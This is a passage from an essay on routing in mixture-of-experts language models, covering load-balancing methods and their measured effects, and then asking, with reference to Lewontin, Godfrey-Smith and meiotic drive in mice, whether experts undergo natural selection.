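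Using experts equally is meant to help each one learn and to keep training fast, but these aims apply over different periods. An expert that processes only computer code can sit idle through a batch of novels and still learn from billions of tokens over a full training run, but the device that holds it cannot recover the idle time. Learning also depends on the tokens each expert receives, while speed depends on the total for each device, so a heavily used expert need not slow training if it shares a device with lightly used ones.

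Engineers can even out the hardware load without changing the router. *ISER-MoE* (2026) describes a system that copies busy experts onto less busy devices. In its recorded traffic, the four busiest of 384 experts received an average of 13 percent of a layer's assignments, compared with 1 percent under equal use. When the experts were spread over eight devices, the four busiest experts on the most loaded device accounted for all of its load above the average in 59 of 61 layers, so a few copies could remove most of the imbalance. *CRAFT* (2026) found that copying helps mainly in layers where the busiest expert carries more than ten times the mean load. In layers where it carried about 2.5 times the mean, placing busy experts on the same device as quiet ones was enough. However, Zhu and colleagues observed that the busiest experts change from batch to batch, so any fixed placement can go out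 of date.

*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) argues for leaving the router unchanged. It treats mild imbalance as natural in a well-trained model and warns that forcing equal loads may disrupt what the experts have learned. That argument holds only if the imbalance helps the model, and hardware measurements cannot show that it does.

### Balance within small batches

The best evidence comes from changing the set of tokens over which the loads must be equal. In a large training run, each device works on a micro-batch, which often contains only a few sequences from a single domain. Common training software calculated the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and averaged the results.

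Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. It receives two micro-batches of equal size, one of code and one of novels. If expert 1 processes all the code and expert 2 all the novels, each receives half the tokens overall, but the loads within each micro-batch are 1 and 0. If the routing shares are close to the loads, the Switch loss for each micro-batch, without its strength constant, is 2, the maximum for two experts. Calculated over both micro-batches together, the loads are 0.5 and 0.5 and the loss is 1, as under perfect balance. Calculating the loss per micro-batch therefore pushes both experts to process half of each kind of text, while calculating it over both together lets them divide the work by subject.

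Qiu and colleagues had the devices exchange their token counts, so that the loads in the balancing loss were calculated over many more sequences. This takes little communication because each device sends only one number per expert. When they had too few devices to cover a large batch, they added up the counts over successive micro-batches. The table compares narrow and wide balancing in otherwise matched models. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

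| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

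Expert biases showed the same effect. In the smallest model, updating them from 512 sequences rather than 4 lowered perplexity from 8.521 to 8.080.

A wider count also includes more tokens and is therefore less noisy, which could have explained the gain. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the loads from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full count, so the gain came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. An overly strong micro-batch loss doesn't explain the gain either, since cutting its weight to a half or an eighth lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154 and 8.159, respectively.

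The experts also specialized more under global balancing, which covers the whole batch. Under micro-batch balancing, each expert was selected about as often for code as for mathematics or literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Under global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The experts selected most often for Chinese text overlapped across several Chinese domains but hardly at all with those for code.

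The choice of balancing method mattered most early in training. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing throughout and 7.199 with global balancing throughout. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing at step 10,000 recovered just over half of the difference, and switching at step 50,000 recovered a third. This fits the feedback between router and experts, in which early assignments shape later ones.

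Global balancing made the largest model's training steps 5.8 percent slower, mostly because the loads were less even at any one moment. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1 percent of the global loss's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent, while perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795. Developers can keep all the experts trained with a strong loss over varied text and add a weak loss over each micro-batch to keep the devices busy.

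All of these runs still encouraged equal use of the experts. Global balancing pushes every expert towards the same load over the whole batch, so the results favour unequal use within a subject, but not unequal use overall.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation. They split each token vector into a part common to all tokens and a part that varies, and show that a router can minimise a simplified balancing loss only if the common part has almost no influence on which experts it selects. In a micro-batch of code, the common part includes whatever marks the text as code, so the router cannot use it to choose experts. In a mixed batch, the same information varies between tokens and can guide the routing. The proof assumes small scores, and the evidence from trained models is indirect. The router of gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing loss, suppressed the common part, while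 the router of Trinity Mini, whose developers used biases instead, did not. The two models also had different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### One pool of experts per document

To make experts specialise, *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricts the tokens in each document to a common pool of experts during training. The model has 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, with eight active per token. The router averages its routing shares over the document and picks the experts with the highest averages for the pool. The pool's size varies at random from 8 experts to all 127.

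Micro-batch balancing conflicts with this rule because it pushes the tokens of a few documents to spread across all the experts, while the pool limits them to some. The clash made training unstable, with sudden jumps in gradient size. Global balancing largely removed the conflict because the total load can be even across experts while different documents use different pools.

After one trillion training tokens, the full EMO model scored about as well as a standard mixture-of-experts model, with 42.8 against 42.4 on MMLU but 12.0 against 13.9 on GSM8K. But when Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy dropped by about 1 point in EMO and by more than 10 in the standard model.

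The standard model seems to have had global balancing too, because the paper lists micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of the older OLMoE. Yet the standard model's experts grouped tokens mainly by features such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's grouped them by topics such as health or politics. Global balancing therefore allows experts to specialise by subject but does not ensure that they will. The comparison also shows that a little-used expert can still be useful, since the standard model needed many experts that ranked low for the subject at hand.

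### A congestion game fitted to training

If balance matters most early in training, a model might tolerate more inequality later. Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, looked for such a change in OLMoE by treating its tokens as drivers who choose between roads. Each expert i has a quality qᵢ and becomes less attractive as its load μᵢ grows. In equilibrium,

μᵢ is proportional to exp(qᵢ − γμᵢ),

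where γ sets how strongly crowding deters tokens. With two experts whose qualities differ by 1, the loads are 73 and 27 percent at γ = 0, 66 and 34 percent at γ = 1, and 54 and 46 percent at γ = 10.

Mouzouni used each expert's average router score as its quality and found the γ that best reproduced the observed loads. A high fitted γ means the loads are much more even than the average scores would suggest. The table gives averages over OLMoE's 16 layers. Evenness is a normalised entropy that equals 1 when all experts are used equally.

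| Training step | Fitted γ | Gap between highest and lowest average score | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.7 | 4.10 | 0.923 |
| 35,000 | 36.0 | 2.78 | 0.974 |
| 100,000 | 27.2 | 2.41 | 0.970 |
| 400,000 | 26.6 | 2.25 | 0.980 |
| 750,000 | 15.9 | 2.19 | 0.979 |
| Final | 8.5 | 2.24 | 0.974 |

The fitted γ peaked at 36–39 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, stayed between 24 and 28 from step 100,000 to step 400,000, and then declined. Mouzouni concludes that training first favours balance and later favours sending tokens to the most suitable experts. By his estimate, the balancing loss, with α = 0.01 and 64 experts, accounts for a γ of only 0.64. He attributes the rest to balance that training has built into the router's weights.

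The fitted values do not support a claim that strong. From step 35,000 to the end, γ fell by three quarters but evenness stayed the same, so the late "relaxation" barely shows in the loads. γ is also very sensitive to small differences when loads are nearly equal. With two experts, changing the loads from 55 and 45 percent to 51 and 49 percent raises γ from 8 to 48.

More seriously, a high γ can arise without any pressure towards balance. Suppose expert 1 scores 3 points higher than expert 2 on 60 percent of tokens and 2 points lower on the rest. Its average lead is 1 point, which would give it 73 percent of the load at γ = 0. If each token goes to the higher-scoring expert, the loads are 60 and 40 percent, and fitting the game to these loads gives a γ of about 3, even though crowding did not affect where any token went. Mouzouni's own tests suggest that such differences between tokens matter.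 On held-out text, the game's error in predicting loads was 0.199, against 0.200 for a softmax with an adjusted temperature. Sorting the tokens into four groups and fitting a separate softmax to each, without the game, reduced the error to 0.133.

The comparison with 0.64 is also doubtful because 0.64 is a weight in the training loss, whereas the fitted γ is in units of router scores. A weak loss can change the scores a great deal over a million steps. Mouzouni acknowledges that his study is observational and that he did not test the effect of changing α.

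The sample was also small. Each checkpoint's estimate uses at most 50 short texts, 673 tokens in all, or about 84 tokens per expert in each layer on average. Resampling the texts gave ranges of 33–39 near the peak and 7–11 at the end, so the decline is more than noise within this sample. But texts averaging 13 tokens represent little of what OLMoE processes. In six of the 16 layers, the fitted γ was close to zero.

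Mouzouni repeated the analysis on OpenMoE-8B, which has 32 experts and selects two per token. γ was zero at 200, 400 and 600 billion training tokens, reached 35.6 at one trillion and fell to 27.3 at 1.1 trillion, where training ended. This reproduces a rise and the start of a decline, but not the long plateau. Qiu and colleagues' switching experiment is better evidence that the early phase is special, because they changed the balancing and measured the effect.

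### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues challenge equal use more strongly in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026). They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and recorded the routing shares of three trained models on the questions. In each layer, they found the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80 percent of domains, then kept those that best combined high and steady rank. They call this group the Standing Committee.

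The committees were small, usually one to five experts, and some held most of the routing share. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts held 70.5 percent, although that model also has two shared experts to handle common work. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of 128 held 67 percent. OLMoE's committees held between 14.5 and 44 percent. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that sparse routing naturally produces a general-purpose core, and that losses that enforce uniform use may work against this core and limit training efficiency and performance.

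These figures are routing shares, which can be far more concentrated than loads. Qwen3 sends each token to eight experts, so five experts can fill at most five of the eight places, or 62.5 percent, even if they hold 67 percent of the routing share. Experts outside the committee fill the remaining places, so they still process tokens.

Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, which may also have exaggerated the overlap between domains. MMLU prompts usually end with the same word, "Answer:", after which the model has to predict a letter whatever the subject. Similar routing at that point would not be surprising, and it is little evidence of which experts processed the chemistry or law earlier in the question. They did examine other tokens in a case study, where words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly activated committee members while technical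 terms were spread over many experts. But they removed no experts and trained no models, so their claim that balancing is harmful remains a hypothesis.

### What expert use reveals

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick reply that similar token vectors must receive similar scores, so a committee may reflect information the vectors share, such as syntax. They also show that a short prompt can be misleading. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts, but the patterns diverged once the model began answering the question.

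They then kept only the 12 most-used of 32 experts in each of the last two layers, based on usage in a single handwritten paragraph. On prompts about four different topics, this raised the prediction loss by less than 10 percent. When the test text also included the answers, the loss rose substantially. The experts that had seemed unnecessary on prompts were needed for generation, so the dominance of a few experts on prompts alone is weak evidence that the others can be removed.

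A text's subject has some influence on routing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified groups of experts with unusually many neurons specific to one domain. On separate text, each group's share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for its own domain than for others.

But an expert that prefers one domain may also have other roles. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a token's vector into a small number of more interpretable features, to find which features best predict the selection of each expert. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters contained each expert's 20 most predictive features. The count would be 1 for an expert with a single subject and about 16.6 for random features. It averaged 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b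 and 10.8 in one of OLMoE. One expert responded to C++ preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they seldom occur together. Micro-batch balancing would also encourage this sharing by splitting each topic across many experts, but they tested neither explanation. Their results depend on how well the autoencoders capture the vectors, and both models are small. Still, the mixed roles explain how an expert that favours Spanish, for example, can also matter for much else, so its use on any one subject is a poor guide to its value.

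### Separating useful inequality from waste

Unequal use of experts seems useful when it varies with the text. An expert that receives many tokens from mathematics and few from novels can still receive as many overall as any other expert, and the models of Qiu and colleagues predicted text better when the balancing loss allowed this variation. Using the same few experts heavily on all text could also be useful if they do work that every text requires, as shared experts do. Capacity is more likely to be wasted when experts are idle on all kinds of text, or when several receive plenty of tokens but have learned much the same thing.

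The number of experts in use is not enough to judge how well a model does. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested balancing the use of experts, with artificial data from a known mixture of experts. Mild balancing increased the effective number of experts in use but did not make training succeed more often. Stronger balancing made it succeed less often, even when the true experts were all equally common.

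Deleting an idle expert is a reasonable way to test whether it is useful, provided that the test text is broad and includes the model's own answers. If the loss does not change on any of the text, the expert is wasted capacity. If the loss rises on some texts, the expert is a specialist, useful for those texts but not for most.

Deleting a busy expert is less informative, because removing one that processes much of the text will nearly always do damage, whether it is especially suited to the work or merely got an early lead. A fairer test would limit the expert's load, send the excess tokens to other experts, continue training, and compare the result with an unrestricted copy trained on the same data. If the restricted model caught up, other experts could have done the work equally well, and the expert's dominance was probably an accident of training. A lasting gap would suggest that the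 concentration was useful, though the change may also have come too late for the other experts to adapt.

Training from scratch would avoid that ambiguity. The Standing Committee hypothesis predicts that a model whose balancing loss exempts a few experts per layer will outperform one that balances them all, when both are trained with the same data and computation across several random seeds. The comparison should also include a model with the same number of permanently active shared experts. If that model did just as well, it would mean that a general-purpose core is useful but doesn't have to emerge from competition among the routed experts.

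## Are experts units of selection?

Biologists reserve the term "unit of selection" for an entity that varies, passes on its traits, and succeeds or fails because of them. An expert can come to dominate its rivals, by luck or by merit, without passing anything on. Its rise can still look like natural selection, because it starts out slightly different from its rivals, does better than they do, and takes over tokens they would otherwise have processed.

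### The biologists' tests

The standard test comes from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heritability). The population evolves as long as all three hold.

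The conditions do not mention genes, and Lewontin applied them to everything from molecules to ecosystems. In one experiment he describes, Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced new variants. When a substance that interferes with copying was present, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers, the variant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to 1 after 41 minutes.

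The conditions do not include competition for a scarce resource. Lewontin points out that two bacterial strains undergo selection even in unlimited broth if one divides faster than the other. The experts' competition for places in a batch therefore does not make them units of selection. Lewontin's account does require reproduction. He argues that natural selection could not act on the earliest organic molecules because none of them served as a template for making more of its kind.

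Richard Dawkins and David Hull distinguished two roles in selection. A replicator, such as a gene, gives rise to reliable copies. An interactor, such as an organism, deals with its environment as a cohesive whole (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and its success determines which replicators leave more copies. An expert resembles an interactor, since the whole subnetwork runs on each token and its output affects its later training. But Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, points out that an interactor matters to evolution in this framework only if it is associated with replicators. In ordinary training, an expert's success does not lead to more copies of it.

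Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, builds on Lewontin's approach but makes the answer a matter of degree. In a symposium on the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss five of its measures:

- how faithfully offspring inherit traits;
- how much the members vary;
- how far one member's reproduction reduces that of others;
- how smoothly fitness changes as traits change;
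- how far differences in reproduction depend on the members' own characteristics.

A population that scores high on all five is a clear case of a Darwinian population, while one with low scores is marginal.

### Variation and success

Experts meet the condition of variation, because their weights differ and they turn the same token vector into different outputs.

Experts neither die nor reproduce in ordinary training, so the closest thing to fitness is growth in routing share or load. That growth depends partly on what an expert computes. Under the squared-error rules, an expert's score rises when its squared error is below the average. If growth in share counts as success, experts also meet the condition of differential success.

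But much of that success depends on the router, which is not part of the expert. In the earlier example, two experts gave identical outputs but started with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first pulled ahead only because of its larger share. Godfrey-Smith, in his reply to the reviewers, describes two nearly identical individuals, one of which is struck by lightning while the other raises a large family. Such differences are weak evidence of selection because they come from luck and not from the individuals' own traits. A lead that comes from the router's random starting weights is similarly weak evidence.

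### What could an expert pass on?

Godfrey-Smith starts with an informal description of reproduction, in which one or more particular individuals are the main cause of a new individual of broadly the same kind. Growth is different because the same individual continues. He admits many borderline cases, including new strawberry plants that grow from runners. If these plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their peculiarities, he accepts that as enough for Darwinian change, even if the process only counts as similar to reproduction.

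An expert's routing share is one candidate for what it passes on. An expert with a share of 0.6 will probably have a share close to 0.6 after the next training step. In the replicator equation, however, a share of 0.6 means that 60 percent of a population's members belong to one type, and new members of that type have parents of that type. In a layer, the whole 0.6 belongs to a single expert. The places in a batch can't serve as the members either, because the router fills every place afresh. Expert 1 might fill 60 of 100 places in one batch and 62 in the next, but none of the 62 is the offspring of a particular place among the 60.

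A second candidate is the expert's weights. A training step changes them only slightly, so we could treat the expert before the step as a parent and the expert after it as its offspring. The resemblance would be very close, but every parent would have exactly one offspring. The Price equation, a standard tool in evolutionary theory, shows why this is a problem. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

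Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is a parent's trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. The first term, the covariance of offspring number and trait, measures selection. If every expert has one offspring, w is always 1 and this term is zero. The second term, which measures how offspring differ from their parents, then accounts for all the change in the experts' weights.

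The third candidate, physical copies, would give an expert offspring in the ordinary sense. Training does not normally produce them, but engineers sometimes do.

### Growth and persistence instead of offspring

Some philosophers argue that selection does not need reproduction. Bouchard, in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), proposes measuring a lineage's fitness by how well it persists. One of his main examples, which Papale discusses, is the quaking aspen. A grove of aspens may be one plant whose trunks share a root system. Such a grove can live for thousands of years, and the largest is thought to cover more than 100 acres. Bouchard argues that the grove succeeds by growing and lasting, and that differences among its trunks can change its make-up over time. On this view, a layer is like the grove and its experts are like the trunks, so an expert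 that gains share has done well even though it has no offspring.

W. Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen take a related approach, which they call "It's the song, not the singer". *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) explains that they replace the requirement of reproduction with a requirement that the same patterns persist over time. Part of the motivation is Gaia, the idea that life and its environment together form a self-regulating system. Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that Gaia could not have evolved by natural selection because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets. If persistence can replace reproduction, that objection is much weaker, and so is the similar objection to experts.

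Papale's own proposal suits experts even better. In it, a minimal form of natural selection needs only memory, meaning inheritance at the level of the whole population, and variation that affects fitness. A mixture-of-experts layer seems to have both. The router and expert weights carry the results of one training step into the next, and the experts differ in ways that affect their shares.

A version of the Price equation shows how much of a layer's improvement would count as selection on this view. If pᵢ is the share of expert i and Eᵢ is its output, the layer's output y = Σ pᵢEᵢ changes at a rate of

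dy/dt = Σ Eᵢ dpᵢ/dt + Σ pᵢ dEᵢ/dt.

The first sum is the effect of share moving between experts, which resembles selection, and the second is the effect of the experts themselves changing. Suppose two experts output 2 and 1, the target is 3, their shares are equal, and the router and experts learn at the same rate. The blended output starts at 1.5. Under the squared-error rules, it initially rises at a rate of 0.19 because share moves to the better expert, and at a rate of 0.75 because both experts move towards the target. A fifth of the improvement therefore resembles selection, whereas all of it would if the experts were frozen and only the router learned.

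Growth in an expert's share of tokens is a better measure of its fitness than persistence, because training does not normally remove experts. A dead expert, which receives few or no tokens, stays in memory, and its weights are among the best preserved in the layer because they get almost no gradient and change mainly through weight decay. If fitness meant only the persistence of a pattern, a dead expert would be fitter than a busy one.

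### Improvement without selection

The case against calling experts units of selection is that their number is fixed during training and that gradients direct how each one changes.

The experts in a layer are usually the same ones at the end of training as at the start, and Godfrey-Smith maintains in his reply to the reviewers that it is a mistake to treat things that do not reproduce as units of selection. The fixed number of experts alone would not rule out selection, since a biological population can stay the same size while some members leave many descendants and others none.

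Papale raises a related objection to Bouchard, using Godfrey-Smith's distinction between distribution explanations, which account for how common existing traits are, and origin explanations, which account for how new traits came to exist. If members of a population only persist for longer or shorter times, selection can change the mix of traits, but the population will probably die out before useful mutations can accumulate. Papale therefore holds that selection produces adaptations only if the population also regenerates.

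The experts in a layer do not die out, and they do acquire new abilities, but these come from gradient descent. In standard evolutionary theory, mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection preserves the useful ones. Suppose an expert outputs 1 when the target is 3. Random changes would raise its output about as often as they lowered it, so improvement would depend on keeping the better variants and discarding the rest. Gradient descent raises the output at once, without any expert having to fail. (Training has some randomness too, because each batch is only a sample of the data.)

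Lewontin's conditions do not require mutations to be blind, so directed change alone does not rule out experts as units of selection. But selection then explains much less about them, because gradients produce their abilities. Shifts in routing share help determine which tokens an expert processes, and so which gradients it receives.

Something can be well adapted without being a unit of selection. In the symposium, Sterelny discusses acacia trees that grow hollow structures for ants, which live in them and guard the tree. The tree and its ants work as a unit, but the unit does not reproduce, because trees and ants reproduce separately. Godfrey-Smith replies that the partnership is an adapted unit, but that no Darwinian process acting on such partnerships produced it. Similarly, an expert can become well suited to its tokens without any selection among experts.

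In ordinary training, experts are not units of selection by Lewontin's or Godfrey-Smith's standards, although a layer may undergo selection in Papale's minimal sense. People who agree on every fact about the layer could still disagree about whether selection occurs in it, because they disagree about whether selection requires reproduction.

### When engineers copy and delete experts

Physical copying removes the main obstacle. It can count as reproduction by Godfrey-Smith's account, even though a computer program does the copying and transfers only numbers. He accepts what he calls formal reproduction, in which a parent determines the form of its offspring without supplying any of its matter. Retroviruses reproduce this way, since infected cells build the new virus particles. In an exchange with Dennett, he also agreed that a child whose genome a computer had assembled from its parents' DNA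 sequences would be their offspring.

Reliance on outside machinery is more controversial. Godfrey-Smith calls entities such as viruses "scaffolded" reproducers and sees such reliance as a reason to doubt that genes are good examples of Darwinian individuals. David Queller disagrees, noting that cowbirds evolve like any other bird even though they lay their eggs in other birds' nests and depend on the foster parents to raise the young. If Queller is right, experts copied by software can still undergo selection, provided the copies vary and their success affects later copying.

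**Upcycling** turns an ordinary transformer into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its trained feed-forward network into several expert positions. If the copies are exact and the output weights add up to one, the layer at first gives the same output whichever experts the router selects. The copies then diverge as they train on different tokens. The experts therefore vary and have a common parent, but they are copied before they start to compete, so an expert that does well leaves no more copies than one that does badly.

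Splitting an expert is less like reproduction, because neither half has to resemble the original on its own. A developer can divide an expert with 4,096 hidden units into two new experts with 2,048 each. The output of a standard feed-forward expert is the sum of its hidden units' contributions (plus a constant in some designs), so the two halves together can reproduce the original output.

Cloning experts throughout training could meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Suppose that every 1,000 steps a program replaces the least-used expert with a copy of the busiest, including its weight vector in the router, and adds small random changes so that the two can diverge. Some experts would then leave many descendants while other lines died out. After enough rounds, every expert in the layer might descend from a single ancestor. Gradients would still direct most of the changes, but experts would also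 undergo real selection.

Fitness might not be heritable unless the program copies the expert's router vector along with its weights. With a random router vector, the copy would compute the same function as its parent but might receive very different tokens, so it might not share its parent's success. If the program copies the vector too, the parent and its copy at first tend to split the tokens that the parent used to receive. This reduces the parent's load, and another expert may be the busiest in the next round. The program would also be selecting for high load, which can come from an early accident rather than better predictions.

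**Pruning** removes experts without copying any. Wang, Bhagia and Min, for example, kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject. An expert's survival then depends on how useful it is for that subject, which is selection by persistence in its simplest form. Pruning has the limitation Papale identifies, because it changes which abilities remain but creates no new ones. Further training can improve the survivors, but again through gradients.

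**Serving-time replication** copies busy experts onto other processors, as ISER-MoE does. DeepSeek's EPLB, a widely used system, usually chooses which experts to copy based on recent loads. The busiest experts get more copies, so success does affect copying. But the model's weights are fixed during serving, so all copies of an expert remain identical and no new variants arise for selection to favour.

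Because the busiest experts change from batch to batch, recent loads can be a poor guide for EPLB. Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *UltraEP* that EPLB sometimes makes the imbalance worse. Their system therefore waits until the router has assigned the tokens in a batch and then copies the experts that are busy in that batch. It makes a copy only if the copy would process at least 1,024 tokens. In training and serving tests, it averaged 94.3 percent of the speed that perfectly even loads would allow.

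UltraEP also works during training, when copies of an expert could diverge, but its design prevents this. Suppose an expert receives 9,000 tokens and the system divides them equally between the original and two copies. Each computes gradients for its 3,000 tokens. The system adds these gradients together and updates only the original, as if the original had processed all 9,000 tokens. The copies have no optimiser state, and the next layer reuses their memory.

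The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* explains that Dawkins called the DNA in a chicken's egg a germ-line replicator and the DNA in its wing a dead-end replicator. UltraEP's copies are dead-end replicators too, because the system always makes new copies from the original. The comparison is imperfect because the copies' gradients help change the original's weights, whereas what happens in a wing cell does not normally alter the DNA in an egg.

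| Practice | Do the copies vary afterwards? | Does success affect later copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Upcycling | Yes | No, because copying happens once |
| Repeated cloning of busy experts | Yes | Yes |
| Pruning | No copies | No, but it affects survival |
| EPLB while serving | No | Yes |
| UltraEP during training | No | Yes, but only from the original |

Only repeated cloning combines lasting variation with copying that depends on success, though some of the other practices produce many more copies.

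### A selection theory for parts of a network

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* outlines a theory called coalitional Darwinism, which its author hopes to apply to circuits in Anthropic's language model Claude. Circuits are groups of connected components that perform a particular function. The theory starts from the biology of how separate replicators combine into a new individual. The post argues that this can happen when a group evolves ways to exclude outsiders, police members that stop cooperating, and suppress internal competition. If the members also reproduce together, selection can act on the group as a unit.

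The theory gives an important role to chance. In a small population, random differences in the number of offspring can hide a small advantage. The post's rule of thumb is that selection can detect an advantage s only if

|s| Nₑ ≥ 1,

where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that matter for these random effects. An advantage of 1 percent therefore needs a population of at least 100. If the 256 routed experts in a layer of Trinity Large were such a population, selection could detect advantages of about 0.4 percent. But the formula describes randomness in numbers of offspring, and experts normally have none. The randomness in their training comes from other sources, such as which tokens are in each batch, so the number of experts cannot simply stand in for Nₑ.

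The post describes the biology as an elaborate metaphor for neural networks and leaves the mathematical connection to later posts. For now, it is a research proposal rather than evidence that selection acts on circuits or experts.

The idea of joint reproduction suggests that the whole model is a better candidate for a unit of selection than the expert. Developers copy entire models, modify the copies by further training, and choose which versions to develop. This process can meet all of Lewontin's conditions. When a developer copies a model without changing its architecture, each expert is copied exactly once, so even the busiest expert in a layer gains no reproductive advantage over one in the same model that received no tokens.

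## Does a dominant expert gain at the model's expense?

An expert that takes over a layer leaves no extra copies of itself, but it leaves the other experts short of tokens, which can make the model worse. In the model that Shazeer and colleagues trained without balancing the experts' load, collapse cancelled the whole benefit of having 256 experts instead of 32. This could be a conflict of interest, in which the expert gains from what harms the model, or a poor solution that training reached through steps that each improved the model.

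### A gene that spreads while harming its carriers

Meiotic drive is a clear case of conflict between a gene and the animal that carries it. An animal normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to half its offspring, so a version spreads mainly by helping its carriers survive and reproduce. A driving gene gets into more than half the eggs or sperm, so it can spread even if its carriers leave fewer offspring.

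The best-known example is the t haplotype of house mice, a block of linked genes that makes up about a third of one chromosome. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) explain in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* that a male with one copy makes equal numbers of t sperm and normal sperm, but a poison-antidote system damages the tails of the normal ones. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013) found that 89.7 percent of 175 offspring inherited t when only the father carried it. When only the mother carried it, 51.8 percent of 203 did, close to the expected half.

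Carriers lose offspring when they mate with each other, because embryos with two copies of t die before birth. Litters from these matings were about 40 percent smaller, at roughly four pups instead of seven. Lindholm and colleagues found no loss of fertility in other matings, although earlier studies had reported a reduction of about 20 percent in male carriers. Male carriers also father very few pups when their sperm compete with a normal male's, according to *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*.

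A rare t still spreads. Nearly all its carriers mate with non-carriers, and carrier fathers pass it to 90 percent of their offspring while carrier mothers pass it to 50 percent. The average is 70 percent, so the number of carriers grows by about 40 percent per generation. In a simple model that Manser and colleagues describe, the spread stops when two thirds of the mice are carriers. A fifth of all embryos would then die from having two copies. Wild populations have fewer carriers, between none and about 30 percent according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, so something else must also limit the spread of t.

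The t haplotype spreads through its own effect on rival sperm, although its carriers would do better with the normal version. By the same standard, an expert is in conflict with its model if some property of the expert raises its share while worsening the model's predictions.

### One loss for the router and the experts

Exact gradient descent leaves little room for such a conflict, because the router and the experts follow the gradient of the same loss. In the limit of very small steps, computed on all the data, that loss can never rise. For the squared-error rules given earlier, Xu and colleagues derive a result equivalent to

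dL/dt = −Σ pᵢ²(cᵢ − c̄)² − η‖R‖² Σ pᵢ²,

where L is the loss ½‖R‖². The first term is the effect of the router's changes and the second is the effect of the experts' changes. Neither can be positive, so any shift of share between experts lowers the loss at that moment or leaves it unchanged.

This holds for the shift as a whole but not for each expert's part in it. In the earlier example with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the third expert had no advantage and gained share only because its rivals' scores were changing. It still gains if its cost is slightly above average (0.1 against 0.01). That gain raises the loss at a rate of 0.002, while the shift as a whole lowers it at a rate of 0.717.

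### Monopoly and division of labour in a toy layer

If no step harms the model, collapse must do its harm by keeping the model from becoming as good as it could have been. Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. Half the tokens are of kind A and half are of kind B, and the router can distinguish them. Each token carries a number x, and x² averages 1. The correct output is 4x for kind A and 2x for kind B, but expert i can only multiply x by a single weight wᵢ.

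| Arrangement | Load of expert 1 | Best weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 processes everything | 100% | w₁ = 3 | 1 |
| Each expert processes half of each kind | 50% | w₁ = w₂ = 3 | 1 |
| Each expert processes one kind | 50% | w₁ = 4, w₂ = 2 | 0 |

Suppose training starts with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0, and the router sends every token to expert 1. This is the right choice at first, because expert 1 is closer to the target on both kinds of token. As w₁ rises to 3, the average error falls from 8.84 to 1 and then stops falling. Since w₂ is still 0, sending the B tokens to expert 2 now would raise their error from 1 to 4 and the average error from 1 to 2.5. The error would fall to zero only with further training after the switch.

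Replacing the t haplotype with its normal counterpart helps the carrier immediately, but replacing the dominant expert with its rival makes the model worse until the rival has trained. The monopoly in this toy layer is therefore a local optimum, better than any arrangement a small change would produce but worse than one that requires a larger change. Equal loads alone would not help, as the second row of the table shows.

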